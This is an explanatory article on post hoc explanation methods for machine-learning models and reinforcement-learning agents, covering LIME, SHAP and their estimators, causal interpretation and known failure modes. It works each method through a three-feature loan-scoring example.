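# Post hoc explanation of machine-learning models and reinforcement-learning agents: LIME, SHAP, related methods and their limits

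## What is a post hoc explanation, and what counts as a cause of a decision?

A post hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's decisions, produced after training by a method separate from the model. The model is a function fitted to past examples. It takes a list of features, such as a patient's age or a borrower's income, and returns a prediction, which may be a probability, a category or a score. A hospital or bank then turns the prediction into a decision, often by setting a threshold. People mostly want explanations for models that are black boxes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as either a function too complicated for anyone to follow or one whose owner keeps it secret. Even a simple formula is therefore a black box to a loan applicant if the bank keeps it secret.

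The account can take several forms. An attribution gives each feature a number for its share of the output or its effect on it. A rule states conditions under which the model keeps giving the same output. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input for which the model gives a different output. A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate the original.

The alternative is a model that people can read directly. In such a model, according to Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, the designers lay out the decision logic explicitly and keep it small enough for a person to follow. Rudin holds that high-stakes decisions should rest on models of this kind. A model's form doesn't guarantee that people can read it, though. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that a deep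 decision tree or a linear model with very many features can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

### A loan model with three features

Suppose that a bank scores loan applicants on three yes-or-no features. Income I is 1 if high and 0 if low, home ownership H is 1 for owners, and postcode P is 1 for one district and 0 for another. Each feature equals 1 for half the applicants. I and H are independent, so all four combinations of the two are equally common. P always equals I in the data, because everyone with a high income lives in the first district. The model is

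score = 0.2 + 0.3I + 0.1H + 0.4IH

and the bank approves any applicant who scores 0.6 or more. The postcode is on the application form, but the formula makes no use of it.

| Income I | Home ownership H | Postcode P (in the data) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | approve |

The applicant to be explained has I = H = P = 1 and a score of 1.0, against an average of 0.5.

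The last term of the formula makes even this small model awkward to explain. A high income adds 0.3 to a renter's score and 0.7 to a homeowner's. Removing this applicant's income lowers the score by 0.7, and removing the home instead lowers it by 0.5. Those losses sum to 1.2, yet removing both lowers the score by only 0.8. Income's share of the score is therefore undefined until someone picks a rule for dividing the part that income and ownership produce together. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, provides one such rule.

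Anyone can read this formula, so the loan model is a black box only if the bank hides it. The model is a good test case because readers can check any explanation of it against the formula.

A local explanation covers one prediction, for example, that this applicant would have been refused the loan if they rented their home. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over many inputs, for example, that nobody with a low income gets a loan. Generalising from a local explanation to a global one is risky, because home ownership determines the outcome for this applicant but makes no difference for anyone on a low income.

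Explanation methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. According to *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, model-agnostic methods use only inputs and outputs, while model-specific methods use internal structure such as the weights of a linear model or the cut-offs in a decision tree. LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs around one input, is model-agnostic. Another survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), notes that a model-agnostic method works on any black box, while a model-specific one can use details of the model to give a better-tailored explanation. The terms are used loosely. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) calls integrated gradients model-agnostic because it applies to any neural network. But that method adds up the slope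 of the output along a path from a reference input to the actual one, so it needs the network's gradients and is not model-agnostic by the 2021 survey's definition.

### When an input causes a decision

An input or an internal part of the model is a cause of a decision if changing it, while keeping the rest fixed, would change the output. For the approved applicant, setting I to 0 lowers the score to 0.3, and setting H to 0 lowers it to 0.5. The bank refuses in both cases. Setting P to 0 leaves the score at 1.0. Income and home ownership are therefore causes of the approval, and the postcode is not.

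Whether an input counts as a cause depends on which output is being explained. The low-income renter scores 0.2. A high income would raise the score to 0.5, still below the threshold, so income is a cause of the score but not of the refusal. Home ownership is not a cause of the refusal either, so no single input causes it, although changing both would reverse it.

The test on the postcode also needed an input that never occurs, a high earner living in the second district. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend tests of this sort. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers someone enters into the algorithm. Those numbers cause the algorithm's output, and an experimenter can set them one at a time even when the true features are strongly correlated. But Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*,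 list inputs unlike the data among the common sources of failure in attribution methods.

Without such tests the postcode looks important, because applicants with P = 1 score 0.75 on average and those with P = 0 score 0.25. The rule "approve homeowners in the first district" reproduces every decision in the data, but it is not faithful, meaning true of what the model computes. Rudin describes a similar dispute over COMPAS, a secret model that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which correlate with race, so ProPublica's model could match the scores well while using a different feature. This doesn't settle whether the scores treat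 people fairly, but it shows that a good match cannot establish which inputs a model uses.

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort evidence using a ladder proposed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association (does A go with B?), the next is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the highest is the counterfactual (for this particular case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. The gap of 0.5 between districts is an association. Setting P to 0 for every applicant is an intervention, and it leaves the average score at 0.5, whereas setting H to 0 for everyone lowers it to 0.35. The three runs for the approved applicant are counterfactuals, which are easy to compute here because the formula has no randomness and anyone who has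 it can rerun it.

An explanation must be faithful, but that is not enough to make it useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues observe that a correct explanation can be too coarse to be of use, such as "the score depends on income". They also had a language model screen papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that only 11% of the 617 papers on explainability contained any formal definition of their objective.

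### Three questions about one decision

The question "Why did the model approve this loan?" may be about the model's inputs, its internal workings, or the world. The three runs above concern the inputs.

Querying a model does not reveal how it computes its outputs. The bank could evaluate the formula, or it could store the four scores in a table and look them up. Both programs return the same score for every input, so a model-agnostic method that makes the same queries must give the same explanation of both. Telling them apart requires inspecting the programs themselves. Mechanistic interpretability does this for neural networks by looking for the internal components that produce a given behaviour.

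Cirillo and colleagues experimented on a network that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. They ran it on a recording of a vacuum cleaner and saved the outputs of its internal modules. Then they ran it on a recording of rain and, partway through, swapped in one saved output. Making the swap in the first block of the network raised the vacuum-cleaner score from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network classified the rain as a vacuum cleaner. The same happened with the corresponding module in either of the next two blocks. An attribution over the input would have marked frequencies and moments in the recording but would not have located any of these modules. The experiment covers only one pair of sounds, so it establishes causes for that pair but doesn't show how the network tells sounds apart in general.

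Finding information inside a model is weaker evidence that the model uses it than changing the information and seeing the decision change. Joshi and colleagues point out that the activity in some layer of a language model may predict whether the model will refuse a request, even though that layer plays no part in producing the refusal. Likewise, a loan program could copy an applicant's postcode into memory and never use it. An inspector would find the postcode there, but altering that copy would not change any score.

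The third question is what causes the outcome in the world, which for a loan is repayment. Its answer can be very different from the answer to the first question, and the best-known example comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One system produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher.

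"The model lowers its estimate when the patient has asthma" is therefore a faithful account of how the model uses its inputs, but it would be false to conclude that asthma protects against death from pneumonia. A hospital acting on that conclusion would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. The faithful answer was still valuable because it exposed the problem. The project's neural networks were more accurate. On one dataset, they ranked a patient who died above one who survived 86% of the time, against 77% for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the features. The team chose logistic regression anyway. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight and correct it, while nobody could tell what similar patterns the networks had learned.

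Researchers often treat an answer to the first question as an answer to the third. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business-research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. It found that 42.5% of them treated explanations of a model's predictions as evidence about the outcome itself, such as what makes hotel guests satisfied. In leading journals the share was 16.1%. Part of the reason may be that people want answers about the world. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 58.8% named understanding patterns in data as a goal of their explanations and 70.6% had used feature attribution, which describes a model.

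The word "cause" is also used in two senses, for causes of real outcomes and for causes of the number that the algorithm returns. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) uses the first sense. It considers how a prediction changes when one feature is switched from 0 to 1 and the others are kept constant, and says that this change does not in general indicate causality. Janzing and colleagues use the second sense and call inputs causes, so the two papers agree on the substance. *FADO* (2026) aims at causes of real outcomes and does not use the predictive model at all. It simulates many processes in which the effect of manipulating each feature is known, and trains a network to estimate those effects from a table of data.

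Researchers disagree about how much causal knowledge an explanation requires. Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, argues that complete answers to all the main questions about data, models and decisions require the true causal model of the system concerned. Janzing and colleagues need to know only that the inputs cause the output to compute what happens to the output when someone sets the inputs. They are plainly right in the case of the approved applicant, because the formula fully determines the decision.

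Karimi's argument is stronger when a refused applicant asks what to do. For example, the homeowner on a low income scores 0.3. The formula shows that a high income would bring approval, but not how to get one. Moving to the first district might give the homeowner access to better-paid jobs. The move would then raise the score by raising income, even though the postcode is not a cause of the decision within the model. Discovering this effect requires knowledge of the world outside the model.

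Raising an applicant's credit score does not necessarily make them more likely to repay. Lipton notes that people can improve their debt ratio, a feature in credit ratings, by asking for larger credit lines while spending as before, which does not improve their ability to repay. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) calls this gaming, and uses "improvement" only for changes that raise the true outcome. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes how advice that ignores this difference can stop working. Applicants follow the advice, for example by opening dummy credit card accounts, which makes the model less accurate. The lender then retrains the model, and the advice no longer works.

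### Agents that make a sequence of decisions

The loan model scores one applicant, and the score has no effect on who applies next. In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the situation it meets afterwards. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard terms. At each step the agent is in a state, which a list of features describes. It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state, possibly with an element of chance. The policy is the rule by which it chooses actions in each state. The return is the sum of rewards from a given time on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

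return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

A delivery robot with a low battery can drop off one parcel now for a reward of 1, after which the battery dies and the episode ends. Or it can go to the charger for a reward of 0 and deliver a full load at the next step for a reward of 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the action value of delivering now is 1 and that of charging is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. A policy that picks the higher action value sends the robot to the charger, so the state value under that policy is 9.

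An attribution might correctly identify the battery reading as a cause of the choice to charge, since the policy would have delivered the parcel if the battery had been full. But this leaves out the later delivery that makes charging worthwhile. Even a complete account of how the state determines the action can omit the consequences that give the action its value, which depend on the environment as well as the agent. Saulières accordingly sorts more than 250 papers by whether they set out to explain a single action, a particular sequence of interactions, or the whole policy.

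The policy also influences which states the agent meets. A robot that always charges early will seldom reach a state with an empty battery, so an average over the states it has visited depends on both the policy and the environment. Retraining the agent can shift the average even if the environment stays the same.

We can test whether the battery reading caused the action by changing the reading and running the policy once. To test whether the action caused the eventual return, we have to change the action and run the environment forward, including its chance events. "Keeping the rest fixed" is then ambiguous, because the later actions could stay the same or the policy could respond to the new states. The action value is defined by letting the policy respond.

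## How does LIME explain a single prediction?

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, makes many altered copies of one input, runs the model on each copy and fits a simple surrogate model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for models too complicated to summarise as a whole. They hoped that even such a model would behave simply enough around a single input for a short weighted sum to imitate it there. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted more than 21,000 papers citing LIME by January 2025.

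### From one input to a weighted sum

LIME first represents the input as a list of on/off switches, one for each part that a person can recognise, such as a word in a text or a patch of an image. In the original input, every switch is on. The explanation can then be about these parts even when the model uses features that may mean nothing to a reader, such as the long lists of numbers, computed from the words, that text classifiers often work on.

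LIME then picks at random how many switches to leave on, and which ones. It builds the altered input that matches those settings and runs the model on it. After a few thousand repetitions it has a table of switch settings and outputs. Altered inputs close to the original count for more in the fit, through the weight

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the original input x and the altered input z. The kernel width σ, also called the bandwidth, sets how quickly the weight falls as z moves away from x.

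The explanation is the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the model and z′ is the list of switch settings for z. The sum measures how badly g fits the model near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a decision tree. For weighted sums, Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero for up to K features and to infinity for more, so the trade-off becomes a search for the best fit with at most K features. An exact search is too slow, so LIME chooses K features with Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fits their coefficients by weighted least squares.

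In one of the paper's examples, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation for one post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

### What a switch stands for

In text, switching a word off means deleting it or replacing it with a placeholder. In images, each switch controls a superpixel, a connected patch of similar pixels, and switching it off paints the patch grey or fills it in some other way. If the fill is black, the explanation may miss black areas that are important to the model, as Tan, Tian and Li (2023) note in *GLIME*. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) compared several methods of dividing images into superpixels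 and found that the parts marked as relevant varied strongly between them.

A numerical feature such as salary has no natural "off" state. The standard software for tables, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analyse in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, divides each numerical feature into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the data. To make an altered row, it picks a random range for each feature and then a random number within that range. A feature's switch is on if the new number lies in the same range as the original. A coefficient therefore describes the effect of having a salary in a certain range. Two applicants who fall into the same ranges on every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model scores them differently.

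Some model behaviour cannot be explained by which parts of an input are present or absent. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues note that no list of present and absent image patches can explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro".

### The loan applicant

The approved applicant from the loan model has all three features switched on, and switching one off sets it to 0. The formula ignores the postcode, so the four combinations of income and home are enough to calculate the fit.

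| Income | Home | Model's score | Fit with equal weights | Fit with no weight on the last row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| on | off | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| off | on | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| off | off | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

With equal weights, the best weighted sum is 0.1 + 0.5 × income + 0.3 × home. It misses every score by 0.1, which changes the decision for the renter with a high income, because the surrogate reaches the threshold of 0.6 while the model gives 0.5 and the bank refuses. If the last combination gets no weight, the best sum is −0.2 + 0.7 × income + 0.5 × home, which fits the other three scores exactly but is far off on the last.

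So income's coefficient is 0.5 or 0.7 for the same applicant and the same model, depending on the neighbourhood. Both values are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.7 is what this homeowner would lose without the high income, and the 0.5 is the average of that loss and the loss a renter would have.

LIME's exponential weights give results in between. If an applicant with one switch off has weight a, and one with both off has weight a², the coefficients are

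income = 0.3 + 0.4/(1 + a)
home = 0.1 + 0.4/(1 + a)

With the default width for a table with three features, *a* is about 0.80, which gives 0.52 and 0.32. The result also depends on which output LIME explains. If it explains the decision, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, income and home get 0.5 each with equal weights, because approval requires both.

The postcode gets a coefficient of zero, because LIME alters each feature independently and so its samples include high earners in the second district.

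### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad classifier to test whether explanations help people notice that a model is bad. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

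The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the model had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

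That is a large change, and the students' new answer was right. But no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. Every student judged a bad model, so it is unclear whether LIME helps people tell bad models from good ones or only makes them more suspicious. The model's reliance on snow is also an easy flaw to see once a picture shows only the patches that mattered.

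In another experiment in the paper, crowd workers, 100 for each condition, chose between two versions of the newsgroup classifier by comparing their explanations. One version scored 94.0% on the original test data but only 57.3% on a separate collection of websites, and the other scored 88.6% and 69.0%. The workers were good at picking the version that did better on the websites. They did so more often with LIME than with a simpler method that removes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes.

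### What the coefficients converge to

As the number of altered inputs grows, LIME's coefficients settle at fixed values, which Garreau and von Luxburg derived for the standard software for tables. With a kernel so wide that all samples count equally, the coefficient of a feature approaches

p/(p − 1) × (average output with the feature in its original range − average output overall)

where p is the number of ranges per feature and the averages run over LIME's altered inputs. This works out as the average output inside the original range minus the average output outside it. The loan features have two values each, so p = 2. Income gets 2 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.5, home gets 2 × (0.65 − 0.5) = 0.3 and the postcode gets 2 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0.

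Garreau and von Luxburg proved that a feature the model ignores always gets a coefficient of zero, but a feature the model uses can get zero too. Suppose that a model's output is the applicant's salary, on a scale from 0 to 10 with applicants spread evenly along it, and that the applicant earns 5.1. With five ranges, the salary lies in the middle one, where the average output is 5. The average over the other four ranges is also 5, so salary gets a coefficient of zero. With four ranges, the average output is 6.25 in the applicant's range and 4.58 over the other three, so the coefficient is 1.67. An applicant who earns 4.9 falls just below the boundary and gets −1.67, although a higher salary always raises the output. The negative coefficient is correct as a comparison of one range with the rest, but most readers would take it to mean that salary counts against the applicant. Garreau and von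 Luxburg saw the same cancellation in an experiment with ten features, where changing from four ranges to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

The kernel width can also hide a feature that the model uses. Garreau and von Luxburg's earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), used weights based on the distance between the actual inputs instead of the switches. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, a width of 1 gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, and a width of 0.53 made the second coefficient vanish. With the standard weights, this cannot happen to a linear model, but changing the width reversed the sign of a coefficient for a non-linear model of wine data.

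LIME has a similar problem with text. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) derives the limit of LIME's coefficients for a classifier built on attention, the mechanism by which language models weigh words against each other. A word's coefficient is close to zero whenever the word contributes about as much as the placeholder that replaces it. A coefficient near zero is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores a feature.

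Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) found in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that LIME's explanations for images, in the limit of many samples, resemble the sum of integrated gradients over each patch, although the two methods work quite differently.

### Why two runs can disagree

In practice, LIME uses far too few altered inputs to reach its large-sample limit, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this the most frequent criticism of the method. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. Each run used 1,000 altered inputs and selected up to five features, but only three features were selected consistently.

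The disagreement was worse for a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs (25 measurements at each of 24 time points). Zhou and colleagues compared the feature lists from different runs using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in either. For two patients and lists of one to five features, the average index was between 0.17 and 0.37, where 1 means identical lists. For film reviews, *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) found that slight changes in the sample size led to very different explanations when there were fewer than about 4,000 samples.

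Taking more samples makes the explanations more consistent, but each sample requires a run of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network. *BayLIME* (2020) points out that the best way to save time is to query the model less, which makes the inconsistency worse. Fixing the random seed, an option that *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) mentions, makes a run repeatable but doesn't bring its explanation any closer to the one that unlimited samples would give.

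For images, Tan and colleagues traced much of the trouble to the weights. At the default width of 0.25, an image with one patch removed has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. If the image has 20 patches, only about 2 in 100,000 random samples have one patch or none removed, and a typical sample, with half the patches removed, has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The standard software also adds a small penalty on large coefficients, and the weights are so small that this penalty outweighs the data. In the loan model, with 250 copies of each of the four combinations, a width of 0.25 and a penalty equal to the sum of the squared coefficients, the coefficient for income is about 0.00002 instead of 0.7, and the one for home is about 0.00001 instead of 0.5.

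### What later variants repair

Tan and colleagues' remedy is to draw nearby samples more often and give every sample the same weight. With enough samples, this version of their method, GLIME, converges to the same explanation as LIME. They report stable explanations from 200 to 400 samples at the default width, where LIME's index was still about 0.4 with more than 2,000. But this comparison makes GLIME look better than it should. By the paper's formula, the chance of switching off any given patch at this width is about one in nine million, so nearly all of those samples would be the unaltered image, and runs could agree even if their explanations contained no information about the patches. GLIME also needed fewer samples than LIME at larger widths, where the comparison is more meaningful.

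Before adding each feature, S-LIME, the method of Zhou and colleagues, tests whether a repeat run would probably choose the same one, and draws more samples if not. On the sepsis network it raised the index to between 0.78 and 1.0, using up to 100,000 samples. It does not address the choice of kernel width, and it cannot make a weighted sum suitable for a model that is far from linear. Zhou and colleagues doubt that a few linear terms can approximate the sepsis network.

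DLIME, another variant, avoids random sampling by fitting the surrogate to real training data near the input. *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that the approximation may be poor where training points are few. Real data also cause a problem in the loan example. Income and postcode are always equal among the bank's real applicants, so any division of income's coefficient between the two fits equally well. DLIME's explanation is stable here, but it can't separate the effects of income and postcode, which is the one thing LIME's artificial applicants got right.

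Other variants change the neighbourhood or the surrogate. One form of GLIME adds small random changes to the input instead of deleting parts of it, so nothing has to be filled in. Users must still choose the size of the changes, and Tan and colleagues found that the best choice depends on how large a neighbourhood the explanation should cover. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) replaces the weighted sum with a non-linear model and reports consistently lower error than LIME on two datasets. In the loan example, adding a single term for income and home together would reproduce all four scores exactly, but the explanation would then be the bank's own formula, and a single number could no longer describe income's effect. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures fidelity by how well the surrogate matches the model on altered inputs around the original, which doesn't show whether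 those were the right inputs to compare.

It is hard to say which variant works best, because Knab and colleagues found that about half of the more than 40 they reviewed had no public code, and that many papers compared their method only with the original LIME. Anchors, a later method from LIME's inventors, gives rules instead of coefficients. SHAP can use the same kind of regression as LIME, but it takes the weights from a theory of fair division, so users don't have to choose a kernel width.

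## How does SHAP divide a prediction among the features?

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, uses a rule from game theory for dividing money that several people earned together according to what each contributed. What one person adds usually depends on who else is already taking part, just as a high income adds 0.3 to a renter's score in the loan model and 0.7 to a homeowner's. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed considering every possible order in which the people could join, one at a time, and paying each person the average amount by which the total rises when they join.

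For n players, the share of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S, or coalition, that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The coalition function v gives the amount that each coalition earns on its own. The fraction is the proportion of orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

### From a payoff to a prediction

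Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko explained predictions this way before Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The players are the features of one input, and the payoff is the model's output. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko filled in values from the training data and averaged the resulting outputs. This avoids retraining the model for every set of features.

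Interventional SHAP works in the same way, with v(S) defined as the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from the input being explained and the others take theirs from a random row of the background data. Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP in its conditional form, which draws the features outside S from their distribution given those in S. They used the interventional average as an approximation that assumes the features are independent. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) report in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* that the interventional version has since become dominant and that the most commonly used software computes it.

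For the approved loan applicant, the background data are the bank's other applicants. The average score is 0.5 when no features are known, 0.75 when only the high income is known, 0.65 when only home ownership is known, and 1.0 when both are known. The postcode changes none of these numbers, so only two orders matter: income before home ownership, and home ownership before income.

| Order of arrival | Income adds | Home adds |
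|---|---|---|
| Income, then home | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Home, then income | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The SHAP values are therefore 0.30 for income, 0.20 for home ownership and 0 for the postcode. They add up to 0.5, the amount by which this applicant's score exceeds the average.

If this applicant rented, the score would fall from 1.0 to 0.5, below the approval threshold of 0.6, and the bank would refuse the loan. Home's SHAP value is only 0.20 because SHAP values don't measure the effect of taking a feature away. A reader who misread the value that way, which is easy to do, would subtract 0.20 from 1.0 and wrongly expect a score of 0.8 and an approval.

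### What the axioms require

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Applied to explanations, they require the following:

- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output, v with nothing known.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same attribution.
- **Null player:** a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
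- **Linearity:** if a model is a sum of simpler models, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

These axioms are enough to work out the loan applicant's values without considering any order of arrival. By linearity, we can explain each term of the formula separately. The term 0.3I is 0.3 for this applicant and 0.15 on average, and only income affects it, so income gets the difference of 0.15. In the same way, home gets 0.05 from 0.1H. The term 0.4IH is 0.4 for the applicant and 0.1 on average. Income and home play identical roles in it, so each gets half of the 0.3 difference, or 0.15. The totals are again 0.30 for income and 0.20 for home.

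Lundberg and Lee stated three conditions of their own. Local accuracy corresponds to efficiency. Missingness requires that any feature absent from the input receive an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows that an older method for decision trees violates consistency. The method follows an input down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average output where the tree splits on it. In the paper's example, the first tree splits on fever first and predicts a disease risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. The second tree splits on cough first and adds 10 to the risk for anyone with a cough. For a patient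 with both symptoms, the older method's credit for cough falls from 40 to 25, although cough matters more in the second tree. The SHAP value for cough rises from 30 to 35.

Lundberg and Lee's three conditions leave Shapley's rule as the only option only if we also assume symmetry, the equal treatment of features. Lundberg and Lee claimed that the three conditions were enough, and Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy of attribution methods repeats the claim, but van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a counterexample and shows that symmetry is needed. A rule that always adds income before home, whatever the model, also meets all three conditions, and it gives our applicant 0.25 for each.

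Many people seem to find that assumption natural. Lundberg and colleagues showed the first of their two trees to 34 crowd workers and asked them to divide a patient's rise in risk from 20 to 80 between the symptoms. An equal split was the most common answer. This is evidence of how people think credit should be shared, but the tree itself doesn't determine how many of the 60 points belong to each symptom, because neither raises the risk without the other.

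### Estimating the values for any model

Three features form 8 coalitions, but 30 features form more than a billion, and each coalition needs a run of the model for every background row. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's model-agnostic method, makes the problem manageable by turning it into a regression like LIME's. It gives each feature a switch, which is on if the feature is known, and fits a weighted sum of the switches to the coalition function. A coalition of s features gets the weight

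(n − 1) / (C(n, s) × s × (n − s))

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The fit must also match v exactly when all the switches are on and when all are off. Under these conditions the coefficients are the Shapley values, a result that dates back to 1988, as Musco and Witter (2024) note in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*.

LIME gives less weight to samples with more switches off, whereas KernelSHAP gives the most weight to coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. In the loan example, the coefficients for income and home must add up to 0.5. Income alone adds 0.25 and home alone adds 0.15, and the regression splits the remaining 0.10 equally between them.

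When there are many features, KernelSHAP evaluates only a random sample of coalitions, so its answer is an estimate. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, repeated the estimate for one prediction 250 times and found that nearly all the error was random variation between runs rather than bias. They showed how to measure this variation during a run and stop once it is small enough. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many. Covert and Lee could prove this rate only for a modified version of KernelSHAP. *Shapley Values* (2025) derived how the original version's estimates are distributed when the sample is large.

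Covert and Lee also found that estimates improve much faster if each sampled coalition is paired with its complement, the features it leaves out. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain why in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. Shapley values depend only on the differences between the output credited to each coalition and that credited to its complement. For the loan applicant, the output with both features minus the output with neither is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the output with income alone minus the output with home alone is 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.1. Income's value is then (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3 and home's is (0.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.2. Sampling in pairs removes the rest of the coalition function, which would only add noise.

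Musco and Witter changed the sampling probabilities. Their Leverage SHAP picks a coalition size at random, with every size equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. They proved that a number of evaluations roughly proportional to n log n is enough to get close to the best possible regression fit, which also bounds the average squared error. In their experiments, the error was about half that of the standard SHAP software. KernelSHAP had no comparable guarantee for a finite number of samples when they first submitted the paper, but later work supplied one.

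Newer estimators fit a more flexible function than a weighted sum to the sampled coalitions, then compute that function's exact Shapley values. *PolySHAP* (2026) uses polynomials, which can represent interactions between features, but the number of terms grows quickly. OddSHAP, by Fumagalli and colleagues, keeps only terms that can affect the Shapley values and selects the important ones using boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees.

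Fumagalli and colleagues compared eleven estimators on eight tasks, allowing about 100 evaluations of the coalition function per feature. On crime data with 101 features, the mean squared error was 2.7 for averaging over random orders of arrival, 0.75 for Leverage SHAP and 0.13 for OddSHAP. OddSHAP had the smallest error on all four tasks with 60 or more features, but at least one other method had a smaller error on each of the four tasks with fewer features.

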